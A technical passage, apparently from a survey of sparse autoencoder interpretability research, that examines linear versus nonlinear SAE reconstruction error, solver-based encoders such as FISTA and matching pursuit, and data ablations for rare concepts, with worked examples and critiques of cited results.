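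Predicting the whole error vector was harder. The average $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as SAEs became wider or used more active latents. Shi and colleagues point out that this average weights every coordinate equally, so it can differ from the share of the error's variance that the regression explains. Suppose one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and is perfectly predictable, and another has a variance of 1 and is unpredictable. The average $R^2$ is 50%, but the regression explains 90% of the variance. Engels and colleagues' summary that about half of the error vector is predictable therefore may not match the share of variance explained.

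At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear error was roughly constant across widths when L0 was fixed, so the improvement from extra latents came almost entirely from the linear error. A rough calculation shows how the proportions change. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of the 9B model, the researchers fitted the total FVU as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the width. The two parts were about equal at 16k latents. If the nonlinear part then stays constant, the rest follows by subtraction:

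| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.311 | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| 131k | 0.251 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| 1 million | 0.219 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Some linear error remains even in the last row, which relies on an extrapolated floor and shares the weaknesses of any such estimate. The nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased at layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, so it is not always constant, though few SAEs were available at those layers.

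The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that larger SAEs reconstructed badly. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

These fractions also depend on how the activations' variance is distributed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction held 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and 78% in Gemma 2 2B. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so errors in other directions look small as a fraction of total variance. In an extreme case, SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Dropping early tokens, as Engels and colleagues did, removes this effect in some models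 but not in others. The effect hardly alters the ratio of linear to nonlinear error, but anyone who compares $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ between layers or models should leave out the dominant direction first.

### Tests of whether the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether the split separates different kinds of error.

The first test applied the length regression to each part. The regression relies on a sum of nearly perpendicular concepts having a predictable length. If the concept directions $w_j$ are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, then $\|x\|^2 = \sum_j f_j^2$. If each concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_j$, then $f_j^2 = s_j f_j$, and the vector $a = \sum_j s_j w_j$ gives $a \cdot x = \|x\|^2$ exactly. The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable. The squared length of the linear error was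 clearly more predictable than that of the nonlinear error, which the researchers took as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned concepts.

But this result partly follows from the definitions. If the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, then any linear function of it is also a weighted sum of directions, because $Bx = \sum_j f_j\,(B w_j)$. The linear error would therefore tend to pass the test whatever the SAE had missed.

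For the second test, they took one SAE with 16k latents from layer 20 of the 9B model and trained two new SAEs, one on the linear part of its error and one on the nonlinear part. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error. A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict when the latents would activate. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error.

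Both differences support the researchers' interpretation, but they are small. The new SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, which would be surprising if that error contained nothing an SAE can learn. The test also used only one original SAE.

The third test measured how each part of the error affects the studied model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction undid some of this damage, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore contains information that helps the model predict text. This test did not show that the two parts are different in kind.

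### A model of where the error comes from

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues proposed that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts plus a dense component that no low-dimensional linear subspace contains. If an SAE learns the $n$ most common of $m$ concepts, its error has three sources:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{j>n} f_j w_j}_{\text{unlearned concepts}} + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

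The last term, introduced error, covers mistakes in how the SAE represents the concepts it learned. The researchers suggested that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned concepts and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. Both would match exactly if the unlearned concepts and the dense component lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned concepts, and if no linear function of the activation can predict the introduced error.

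They tested the split on artificial activations with known errors. They took the reconstructions from a 16k SAE, which are sparse sums of known vectors, and passed them through the same SAE again. They masked some dictionary vectors to create unlearned concepts, added noise to the input to create a dense component, and added noise to the output to create introduced error. The split recovered the amounts well. Input noise had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimated dense component and 0.14 with the estimated introduced error. For output noise, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.90.

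A second simulation used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions to represent concepts, with about 100 active at a time, and masked some of them without adding noise. All of the error came from unlearned concepts, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, it rose and then fell as the researchers masked more concepts.

The earlier example of two concepts in one dimension, $x = f_1 - f_2$, shows why this happens. Suppose an SAE has a latent for concept 1 but none for concept 2. When both concepts are rare, its error is almost exactly $-f_2$, which is one missing concept with its own direction. But a linear map of $x$ treats concept 2 as the negative of concept 1, so its best prediction of the error is $x/2$, which leaves half of the error unexplained. The method would count that half as nonlinear.

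The same reasoning explains the curve in the simulation. Suppose the learned and unlearned concepts are independent and both spread their variance evenly over the same dimensions, with a fraction $q$ of the variance in the unlearned ones. The best linear prediction of the error is $qx$, so the total FVU of $q$ splits into

$$\text{linear} = q^2, \qquad \text{nonlinear} = q(1-q).$$

The nonlinear part is a parabola in $q$ that is zero at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ and peaks at $q = 1/2$. It shrinks slowly as SAEs improve. If wider SAEs reduced $q$ from 0.31 to 0.22, the linear error would halve, but the nonlinear error would fall by only a fifth. An error consisting only of unlearned concepts could therefore produce much of the pattern seen in Gemma, including the lower $R^2$ for wider SAEs.

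Real activations probably lie between the two simulations. Engels and colleagues note that random vectors are a poor imitation of language model activations. But the more successful simulation used only concepts that an SAE had already found, and unlearned concepts may overlap more with other concepts. Until someone measures that overlap, a large nonlinear error doesn't rule out missing concepts.

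### When an SAE ignores a whole subspace

Linear error also doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE missed a concept. If an SAE ignores a subspace, the error there is the activation's component in that subspace, which is a linear function of the activation whatever the subspace contains.

Take activations with two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The first has a normal distribution with variance 3, and an SAE with two latents, pointing along $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, reconstructs it exactly. The SAE ignores the second coordinate, so apart from a constant the error is

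$$e = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

The matrix is the same whatever $x_2$ contains. The table compares three possibilities in which $x_2$ has a variance of about 1.

| Content of the second coordinate | Total FVU | Share of error that is linear | $R^2$ for the error's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparse concept: 10 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
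| Dense noise with a normal distribution | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| A curve: $x_2 = 0.24\,(x_1^2 - 3)$ | 0.25 | 100% | 0.57 |

Only the first row contains a missing sparse concept. In the third row, the activations lie on a parabola, so $x_1$ fully determines $x_2$. The regression on the error vector gives the same result for all three rows.

The length regression does distinguish them here, so the high scores in Engels and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the error isn't mainly symmetric noise. But the regression doesn't test for sparsity, because any property that takes only two values gets a perfect score, even one present on 30% of inputs. The square of a two-valued quantity is a linear function of that quantity.

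Engels and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since their model includes the dense component in the linear error. They also suggest that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, and propose adding a small dense channel to the SAE to capture them.

There is good evidence that dense subspaces exist. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. Across the model's layers, some dense latents tracked the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph, and others affected how uncertain the model's predictions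 were. The SAE in this experiment had learned latents for the dense structure, so the result doesn't show how much of that structure other SAEs leave in their errors.

Theory also limits which concepts an SAE can cleanly ignore. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses dictionaries with ideal codes and a penalty of $2\lambda$ times the sum of the code's values. Suppose the dictionary lacks a concept with direction $u$, and $s$ is the concept's strength minus its average. For the dictionary to be optimal, every latent's vector $w_d$ must satisfy

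$$\min_{z_d = 0} \frac{\lambda s}{\sigma_s^2} \;\le\; -\,w_d \cdot u \;\le\; \max_{z_d = 0} \frac{\lambda s}{\sigma_s^2},$$

where both vectors have length 1, $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of $s$, and the minimum and maximum cover the inputs on which latent $d$ is inactive.

The range is wide if the missing concept varies widely on those inputs, so the dictionary can leave the concept in the error, but it shrinks to a single point if the concept never occurs on them. Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, an optimal "dog" latent has to absorb part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the studied model. This is similar to hedging in narrow SAEs. A concept unrelated to the learned ones can thus remain intact in the linear error, while an existing latent will absorb part of a more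 specific version of a learned concept.

Dorrell also used a related condition to look for missing structure in new data. An SAE trained on web text violated the condition most clearly on computer code, in latents that responded to whitespace. This suggests that the error on code contained patterns that the dictionary could have captured.

### What the nonlinear error measures

Because the error is the activation minus the reconstruction, the nonlinear part depends on the SAE's own output. Engels and colleagues mention this as a reason for caution about one of their results, in which the reconstruction predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. The relationship is in fact exact:

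$$e - Bx - c = -\big(\hat{x} - [(I - B)x - c]\big)$$

The expression in square brackets is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction from the activation. The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of its input. An SAE that always outputs the average activation has no nonlinear error, and neither does a linear autoencoder, whatever the distribution of activations. A low $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is good only if the total error is also low.

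It is also misleading to treat the nonlinear error as the nonlinear part of the studied model's representation. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that this error may not consist only of nonlinear structure, and that the predictable error may not consist of interpretable concepts.

Two further results give some idea of where the nonlinear error comes from. A stronger encoder left this error almost unchanged, so imperfect codes explain little of it. SAE reconstructions of the preceding attention layer, the preceding MLP layer and the previous layer's output each predicted 4 to 14% of it. This is modest, but these predictions don't use the reconstruction from the SAE under study, so they can't follow directly from the definition of nonlinear error.

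The linear error may also include mistakes about concepts the SAE has learned. Shrinkage is an obvious possible cause, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If shrinkage affected all latents equally, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the regression does more than reverse uniform shrinkage. Unequal shrinkage across latents could still explain some of the linear error.

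### SAEs trained on clinical text

One way to test whether linear error contains learnable structure is to see whether a different SAE can learn it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* compares Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on medical text. The researchers used about 195,000 clinical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They repeated Engels and colleagues' analysis at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B across a range of widths and sparsity levels.

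On clinical text, the specialised SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the general SAEs, and the length and direction of their errors were harder to predict from the activation. These results are better evidence that the general SAEs missed some structure than a high $R^2$ alone would be. If the general SAEs' linear error had been only dense noise, specialised SAEs of similar width and sparsity should have had the same difficulty with it. At least some of that error was evidently structure that an SAE can learn from suitable data, though the improvement doesn't show which concepts the general SAEs lacked.

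However, the specialised SAEs had a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$. The paper describes what remains as "a smaller, more purely nonlinear residual". $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is a fraction of the activation's variance, not of the error, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error grew even though the total error shrank. With invented numbers, the linear part could fall from 0.25 to 0.04 while the nonlinear part rose from 0.15 to 0.18, reducing the total from 0.40 to 0.22.

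This increase isn't necessarily a bad sign, since an SAE that learned nothing would have no nonlinear error. But it counts against the paper's conclusion that domain-specific SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the concepts in their domain. If unlearned concepts overlap with learned ones, some of them will be in the nonlinear part.

Researchers can also train a second SAE on the error of the first. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this with text from a particular domain and adds the two SAEs' outputs. The original dictionary stays the same, so the new latents can represent only what the first SAE missed or represented badly. Researchers can then look for the missing concept in these latents instead of inferring its presence from an $R^2$.

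### Using the split to study one concept

Training a new probe for the missing concept on the linear error $Bx$ would give an almost meaningless result. A probe with weights $v$ on $Bx$ gives the same scores as a probe with weights $B^\top v$ on the activation $x$. If $B$ is invertible, the linear error contains all the information in the activation, so a new probe could detect any linearly readable concept, including those that already have good latents.

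Researchers can avoid this by keeping the probe from the original activation unchanged, as in the four-object test. Its score then divides into three parts:

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot \hat{x} + v \cdot (Bx + c) + v \cdot (e - Bx - c)$$

If a linear probe can read a concept perfectly, the nonlinear error adds nothing to the gap between inputs with and without the concept. This is because least squares makes the nonlinear error uncorrelated with every linear function of the activation, including the one that indicates whether the concept is present. The gap in the linear error therefore equals the gap in the whole error, which the four-object test already measures. This holds only if the regression used the same mix of inputs as the probe test.

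The split is therefore more useful for comparing whole SAEs than for diagnosing one missing latent. If the linear error falls when researchers add latents or change the training data while keeping L0 fixed, the earlier SAE probably missed something learnable. If the error doesn't fall, it may consist of dense or curved structure, or come from concepts too rare for any of the SAEs to have learned.

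## Replacing the SAE encoder with direct optimisation

A concept can seem to be missing even when the dictionary has the right vector for it, because the SAE encoder activates the wrong latents. To check for this, researchers freeze the trained dictionary, discard the encoder and search for the best sparse code for each activation. If these codes are much better than the encoder's, the encoder is at fault. If they are hardly better, either the dictionary is bad or no dictionary of that size and sparsity could do well.

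Researchers call the SAE encoder's single pass amortised inference. The solver starts from scratch on every activation, which is called per-sample inference and is much slower. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, one GPU processed about 1.8 million tokens per second with a trained encoder and 13,000 with a solver. Lewis Smith (2024) replaced the SAE encoder with a solver in a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mainly to judge dictionaries separately from their encoders.

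### How the solvers work

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors and $x$ is the activation minus the decoder's offset. The version for nonnegative codes works as follows:

1. Set every latent to zero.
2. Compute the residual $x - Dz$, the part of the activation that the current code fails to reconstruct.
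3. Take the inner product of each dictionary vector with the residual, multiply it by a small step size $\eta$, and add the result to that latent's value.
4. Subtract $\eta\lambda$ from every value and set negative values to zero.
5. Move each value a little further in the direction it has just moved, and return to step 2.

The first pass is almost the same as a ReLU encoder that uses the dictionary vectors as its weights. Later passes, usually 100 to 300, can set latents back to zero. Because the problem is convex, FISTA converges to the global minimum.

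Greedy pursuit chooses one latent at a time. Matching pursuit, the simplest version, finds the dictionary vector whose inner product with the residual is largest, uses that inner product as the latent's value, and subtracts the latent's contribution from the residual. It repeats this until $k$ latents are active. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the vector just chosen, so the error never grows. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the values of all the chosen latents after every step. Gradient pursuit approximates that refit with a single gradient step, which is faster on a GPU.

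For example, suppose a dictionary has the vectors $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$, and an activation contains concept 1 at strength 2 and concept 2 at strength 1, so $x = (2, 1, 0)$. A TopK encoder that uses the dictionary vectors as its weights computes the inner products 2, 1 and 1.6. With $k = 2$, it keeps latents 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Latent 3 scores highly only because $d_3$ overlaps with $d_1$.

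Matching pursuit also chooses latent 1 first, but then subtracts its contribution, which leaves $(0, 1, 0)$. This residual has an inner product of 1 with $d_2$ and 0 with $d_3$, so matching pursuit chooses latent 2 next. FISTA with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $(0.95, 0.45, 0.75)$ after one pass, so latent 3, the wrong latent, is still larger than latent 2. In later passes, latent 3 shrinks to zero once latent 1 accounts for more of the activation.

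| Method | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | (2, 0, 1.6) | 3.56 |
| Encoder's latents with the best possible values | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Matching pursuit | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| FISTA | (1.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.02 |

Refitting only the values, as in the second row, is also a useful control on real SAEs. It shows how much of a solver's advantage comes from correcting the latents' strengths, including correcting for shrinkage, and how much comes from choosing different latents.

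Solvers can also return the wrong code. If $x = 2d_1 + d_3$, matching pursuit gives latent 1 a value of 2.8 instead of 2, because $d_3$ points partly in the same direction as $d_1$, and latent 3 then gets 0.36 instead of 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects both values, but it can't drop a latent that it chose wrongly. Finding the best code with at most $k$ latents is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. A solver's improvement over the encoder is therefore a lower bound on the encoder gap, provided the solver uses no more active latents than the encoder did.

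### Why one pass is not always enough

In the example, training could have fixed the encoder. Three independent vectors in three dimensions have an exact inverse, so an encoder with separate weights could compute every strength correctly. No such inverse exists when there are more concepts than dimensions.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code. The proof assumes that there are $N$ concepts in $M < N$ dimensions and that any combination of up to $K$ concepts can occur, where $K \geq 2$. It also assumes that the activations approximately preserve the lengths of sparse codes and that $M \geq K\log(N/K)$, so that an ideal solver could succeed.

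The proof assumes a perfect ReLU encoder and derives a contradiction. Let $p_{ij}$ be the value of latent $j$ before the ReLU when only concept $i$ is present. Then $p_{ii}$ must equal the concept's strength, and $p_{ij}$ can't be positive for any other latent. When concepts $i$ and $j$ occur together, the value of latent $i$ is $p_{ii} + p_{ji}$ by linearity. This must still equal the strength of concept $i$, so $p_{ji} = 0$. Repeating the argument for every pair shows that the $N \times N$ matrix of these values is diagonal with nonzero diagonal entries, so it has rank $N$. But the values are linear functions of an $M$-dimensional activation, so the rank can't exceed $M$.

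The three concepts 120° apart show why $K$ has to be at least 2. The one-pass encoder recovered each concept perfectly when it occurred alone but failed when two occurred together. Adding biases doesn't fix this. Replacing ReLU with TopK or JumpReLU doesn't fix it either if concepts can vary in strength, because neither function changes the values it keeps.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. An encoder fails its standard by getting one strength slightly wrong on one rare combination, an error that a researcher could ignore if they only want to know whether a concept has a latent. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work proved that an encoder recovers random codes with high probability if it starts close to the right weights. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders with more layers or repeated refinement, such as Vompa, which adds learned refinement steps to a TopK SAE.

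### Experiments with known codes and dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial 8-dimensional data built from 16 concepts, with 3 concepts active at a time. They scored codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each concept with one latent and averages the absolute correlations. A perfect score is 1.

When the researchers trained encoders directly on the true codes, the best multilayer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The choice of encoder also clearly mattered when they supplied the true dictionary instead. Multilayer encoders did nearly 10% better than the one-pass encoder, and optimising the codes for each activation did best.

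The result changed when each method had to learn its own dictionary. Replacing the SAE encoder with a solver after training made little difference. Classical sparse coding, which uses a solver throughout training, produced codes with an MCC more than 10% higher. Its dictionary was also about 10% better than the SAE's, as was the dictionary of an SAE with a multilayer encoder. The encoder therefore affects which dictionary an SAE learns, and replacing it after training leaves that dictionary unchanged. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise links absorption, splitting and dead latents to the shared encoder's effects on training.

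In GPT-2 small, O'Neill and colleagues trained three SAE-like models with 16,896 latents each. A multilayer encoder gave a slightly lower error than a one-pass encoder (0.055 versus 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 versus 36). A language model's descriptions of the multilayer encoder's latents also predicted their activity better, with a median $F_1$ of 0.83 compared with around 0.6 for the one-pass encoder. This is evidence against the idea that stronger encoders produce less interpretable latents. But the multilayer version had twice the share of dead latents, and each model learned its own dictionary, so the differences may not come from the encoder alone. An iterative solver scored about the same as the one-pass encoder, but the researchers had not optimised it for an experiment of this size.

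### Blaming the dictionary

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* used the swap to investigate why SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. The artificial activations were sums of random directions, usually with 10 concepts active. During training, concept 1 occurred with only half of the other concepts, and the test paired it with the other half. The researchers compared four arrangements:

| Dictionary | Method for computing codes | MCC |
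|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | At least 0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | About 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |

Classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for codes and updating the dictionary. The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum for the true dictionary, 0.83 rather than 0.95, probably because 0.83 is for new combinations and 0.95 is for familiar ones. By either figure, FISTA did far better with the true dictionary than it usually did with an SAE's, so the researchers blame the SAE's dictionary.

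How much the encoder contributes depends on the solver's settings. The main comparison used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for FISTA, a thousand times the penalty in SAE training. With the best $\lambda$ and 5,000 concepts, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4. The true dictionary reached about 0.95, so FISTA closed roughly a fifth of the gap. This may explain why the main text reports no meaningful improvement from replacing the encoder, while an appendix reports a consistent one.

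TopK SAEs may be an exception. With 100 concepts, their dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA apparently reached an MCC of 0.87 with this dictionary before updating it. But in a sweep over sample sizes, also with 100 concepts, the MCC of the TopK SAE's own codes levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45. If these figures are comparable, the encoder was the main problem for this SAE. According to the text, the dictionary's advantage disappears in larger problems, although one figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

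The experiments also don't test a one-pass encoder with the true dictionary, which would be an informative comparison. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that it would do worse than a solver. A bad dictionary can hide a bad encoder, because better codes help little when the dictionary's vectors point the wrong way. An appendix to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls the encoder "the bottleneck", but the evidence is a comparison of whole SAEs with FISTA on the true dictionary, which changes both the encoder and the dictionary at once.

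A small test with three concepts in two dimensions shows that an encoder can fail on new combinations even when it has plenty of capacity. With an extra layer of 256 units, the SAE recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it mapped every example of a new combination onto a familiar one.

#### More concepts and more data

The researchers varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. Classical dictionary learning worked well up to about 500 concepts and then got worse. At 5,000, neither it nor the SAEs found the right directions. They conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem.

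However, every run in this sweep had only 5,000 training examples. With 10 concepts active at a time, each concept occurred about 500 times when there were 100 concepts, but only 5 times when there were 10,000. In the separate sweep over sample size, which used 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning had an MCC of about 0.5 when each concept occurred about 10 times and 0.98 when each occurred about 100 times. So its failure with thousands of concepts could be largely due to a lack of data.

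A shortage of training data doesn't explain the SAEs' failure with 100 concepts. Even with 100,000 training examples, the ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. That steep decline suggests a training problem. All the SAEs used the same optimiser settings, so tuning each one separately might have improved some of them.

### Results on language models

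*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares classical dictionary learning with linear probes and TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained probes on each method's codes and on the raw activations.

| Studied model | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

The advantage over raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points in both models. For Pythia, that is about 14 of the 8,000 test examples (1,000 per dataset). The advantage over the SAE on Gemma was larger, ranging from 0.31 to 2.24 points across all eight datasets.

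The caption above the Pythia results wrongly names Gemma-2-2B; the numbers match the text's account of Pythia. The text also says that SAE codes never beat raw activations, but on AG News with Gemma they scored 94.62% against 94.55%, a difference well within the uncertainty. A corrigendum replaced the standard deviations in the Gemma table with standard errors, which are about 40% smaller for three runs, so the margins now look more certain. None of this changes the ranking of the averages.

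A more important limitation is that classical dictionary learning changes both the dictionary and the codes, so we can't tell from these results which change helped. The Pythia SAE was also trained on only 50,000 tokens. The probes could combine thousands of latents, so a small gain in their accuracy is weak evidence about whether any particular concept has a latent.

Engels and colleagues tested a stronger encoder by using gradient pursuit to recompute the codes while keeping the SAE dictionaries fixed. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and allowed each activation exactly as many active latents as the SAE had used. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error was almost unchanged. Most of the total error remained whether the 3 to 5% is a relative reduction, which would lower an FVU of 0.31 to about 0.30, or a drop in percentage points, which would lower it to between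 0.26 and 0.28.

They suggest that pursuit mainly corrected simple linear errors such as shrinkage. That fits the results, but they did not test it by keeping the encoder's selection of latents and refitting only the latents' values. Their experiment also can't show whether the remaining error comes from a bad dictionary or from structure that no dictionary of that size could capture.

The gain from a solver varies greatly between SAE designs. The 15 to 25% improvement in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* is a reduction in the length of the error vector, equivalent to cutting the squared error by roughly 28 to 44%. But the dictionary vectors in that Pythia-70M experiment had only 7 to 200 nonzero entries out of 512, and the encoder had to use the same weights as the dictionary. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the researcher measured how much of the model's performance each reconstruction preserved,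 where 0 is the result of replacing the activation with zeros and 1 is the original performance. The solver raised this score by up to 0.118 for sparse dictionary vectors but by only 0.003 to 0.007 for ordinary ones. This small gain is weak evidence about wide SAEs, because the ordinary SAEs had just 240 or 816 latents for 2,048-dimensional activations, and O'Neill and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply when there are fewer latents than dimensions.

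Smith replaced the encoder with direct optimisation to compare dictionaries at equal sparsity. On a one-layer language model, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 gave better results than dictionaries trained at lower L0, even when the solver could use only about 20 latents. Random dictionaries did very badly. The better results from the higher-L0 dictionary agree with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that training with too low an L0 mixes concepts. They also suggest that researchers who want very sparse codes may do better to train at a higher L0 and reduce it afterwards.

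### When a lower error is misleading

On artificial data, researchers can replace an SAE's dictionary with the true one and measure how much the codes improve. Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real model, so researchers have to judge solvers by reconstruction error or task performance. A code with lower reconstruction error can still give a less accurate account of the features in the activation.

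Suppose a dictionary contains only $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, and an activation contains concept 1 at strength 2 plus an unlearned concept with direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ at strength 1. An encoder that sets inner products below 1 to zero activates only latent 1, leaving a squared error of 1. A solver that may use two latents also activates latent 2 at 0.6, which lowers the error to 0.64. Concept 2 is absent, but the solver activates latent 2 because it helps reconstruct part of the unlearned concept.

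There is evidence that this happens in trained SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder on artificial data. As they increased the overlap between concepts, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true concepts less well. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that such SAEs recovered hierarchical concepts that standard SAEs missed, so a stronger encoder can help when its assumptions suit the data.

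Smith's comparison suggests that such errors are most likely among weak activations. For one interpretable latent, the encoder and the solver gave closely matching values when the latent was strongly active, but barely correlated values when it was weakly active. Smith could not tell whether the weak values were noise or signs of a concept that the two methods detected differently.

Labelled examples can help show whether the encoder or the dictionary is responsible for a single missing concept. Researchers can repeat the search for the best latent using the solver's codes, then test that latent on held-out inputs, including some that contain related concepts but not the concept itself. If a latent now detects the concept reliably, the dictionary had a suitable vector and the encoder failed to use it. If none does, researchers can estimate the concept's direction from labelled examples, add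 it to the dictionary and run the solver again. If the new latent activates on inputs that contain the concept and lowers the reconstruction error there, this would suggest that the dictionary lacked a suitable vector.

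## Varying the SAE's training data

Labelled examples can show that a dictionary lacks a suitable vector, but not why training failed to find one. Researchers can use a data ablation to test whether the SAE's training data is the reason. They keep the studied model fixed and add, remove or replace part of the text used to generate the SAE's training activations.

The studied model's activations on a given input are the same regardless of which SAE is applied to them. So if an SAE trained on different data has a latent that detects the concept on the same test inputs, the activations must contain the concept in a form an SAE can use. A successful linear probe is weaker evidence of this because it is trained with labels, which an SAE doesn't have.

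A negative result is harder to interpret, because the new data may still contain too few examples of the concept, or the concept may not have a sparse direction of its own. A new latent can also be misleading, because some datasets lead SAEs to learn combinations of concepts.

### Why rare concepts lose out

Suppose a ReLU SAE has no latent for a concept that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Each occurrence adds $a^2$ to the loss. If the SAE gains a latent for the concept, shrinkage and the sparsity penalty still cost $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$ per occurrence. The new latent therefore reduces the average loss by

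$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

whenever $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. This is positive for any $p$ above zero, so an SAE with unlimited latents, data and training would learn the concept however rare it was.

Real SAEs have a limited number of latents, and the best dictionary leaves out the concepts that reduce the training loss least. Among equally strong concepts, those are the rarest. A rare concept may also be missing from the training data. If it appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a sample of $U$ independent activations has probability $(1-p)^U$ of not containing it, as Koriagin and colleagues point out. For a concept on one token in 10 million, that probability is 14% with 20 million activations and negligible with 160 million. Neighbouring tokens tend to share concepts, so the real probability of missing one is higher. Repeating the same activations can't add a concept that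 they lack.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing latents in SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Their largest SAE, which nominally had 34 million latents, contained latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it. A person then judged whether any description named the concept, or part of it, as the latent's main subject. This search would miss a relevant latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor description.

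The model's knowledge of the boroughs also doesn't prove that the SAE missed anything. Sonnet stores the names somewhere, but the middle layer may not represent each borough along its own direction. A probe on the same activations could have tested whether it does. The SAE could also represent a borough with a group of latents. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

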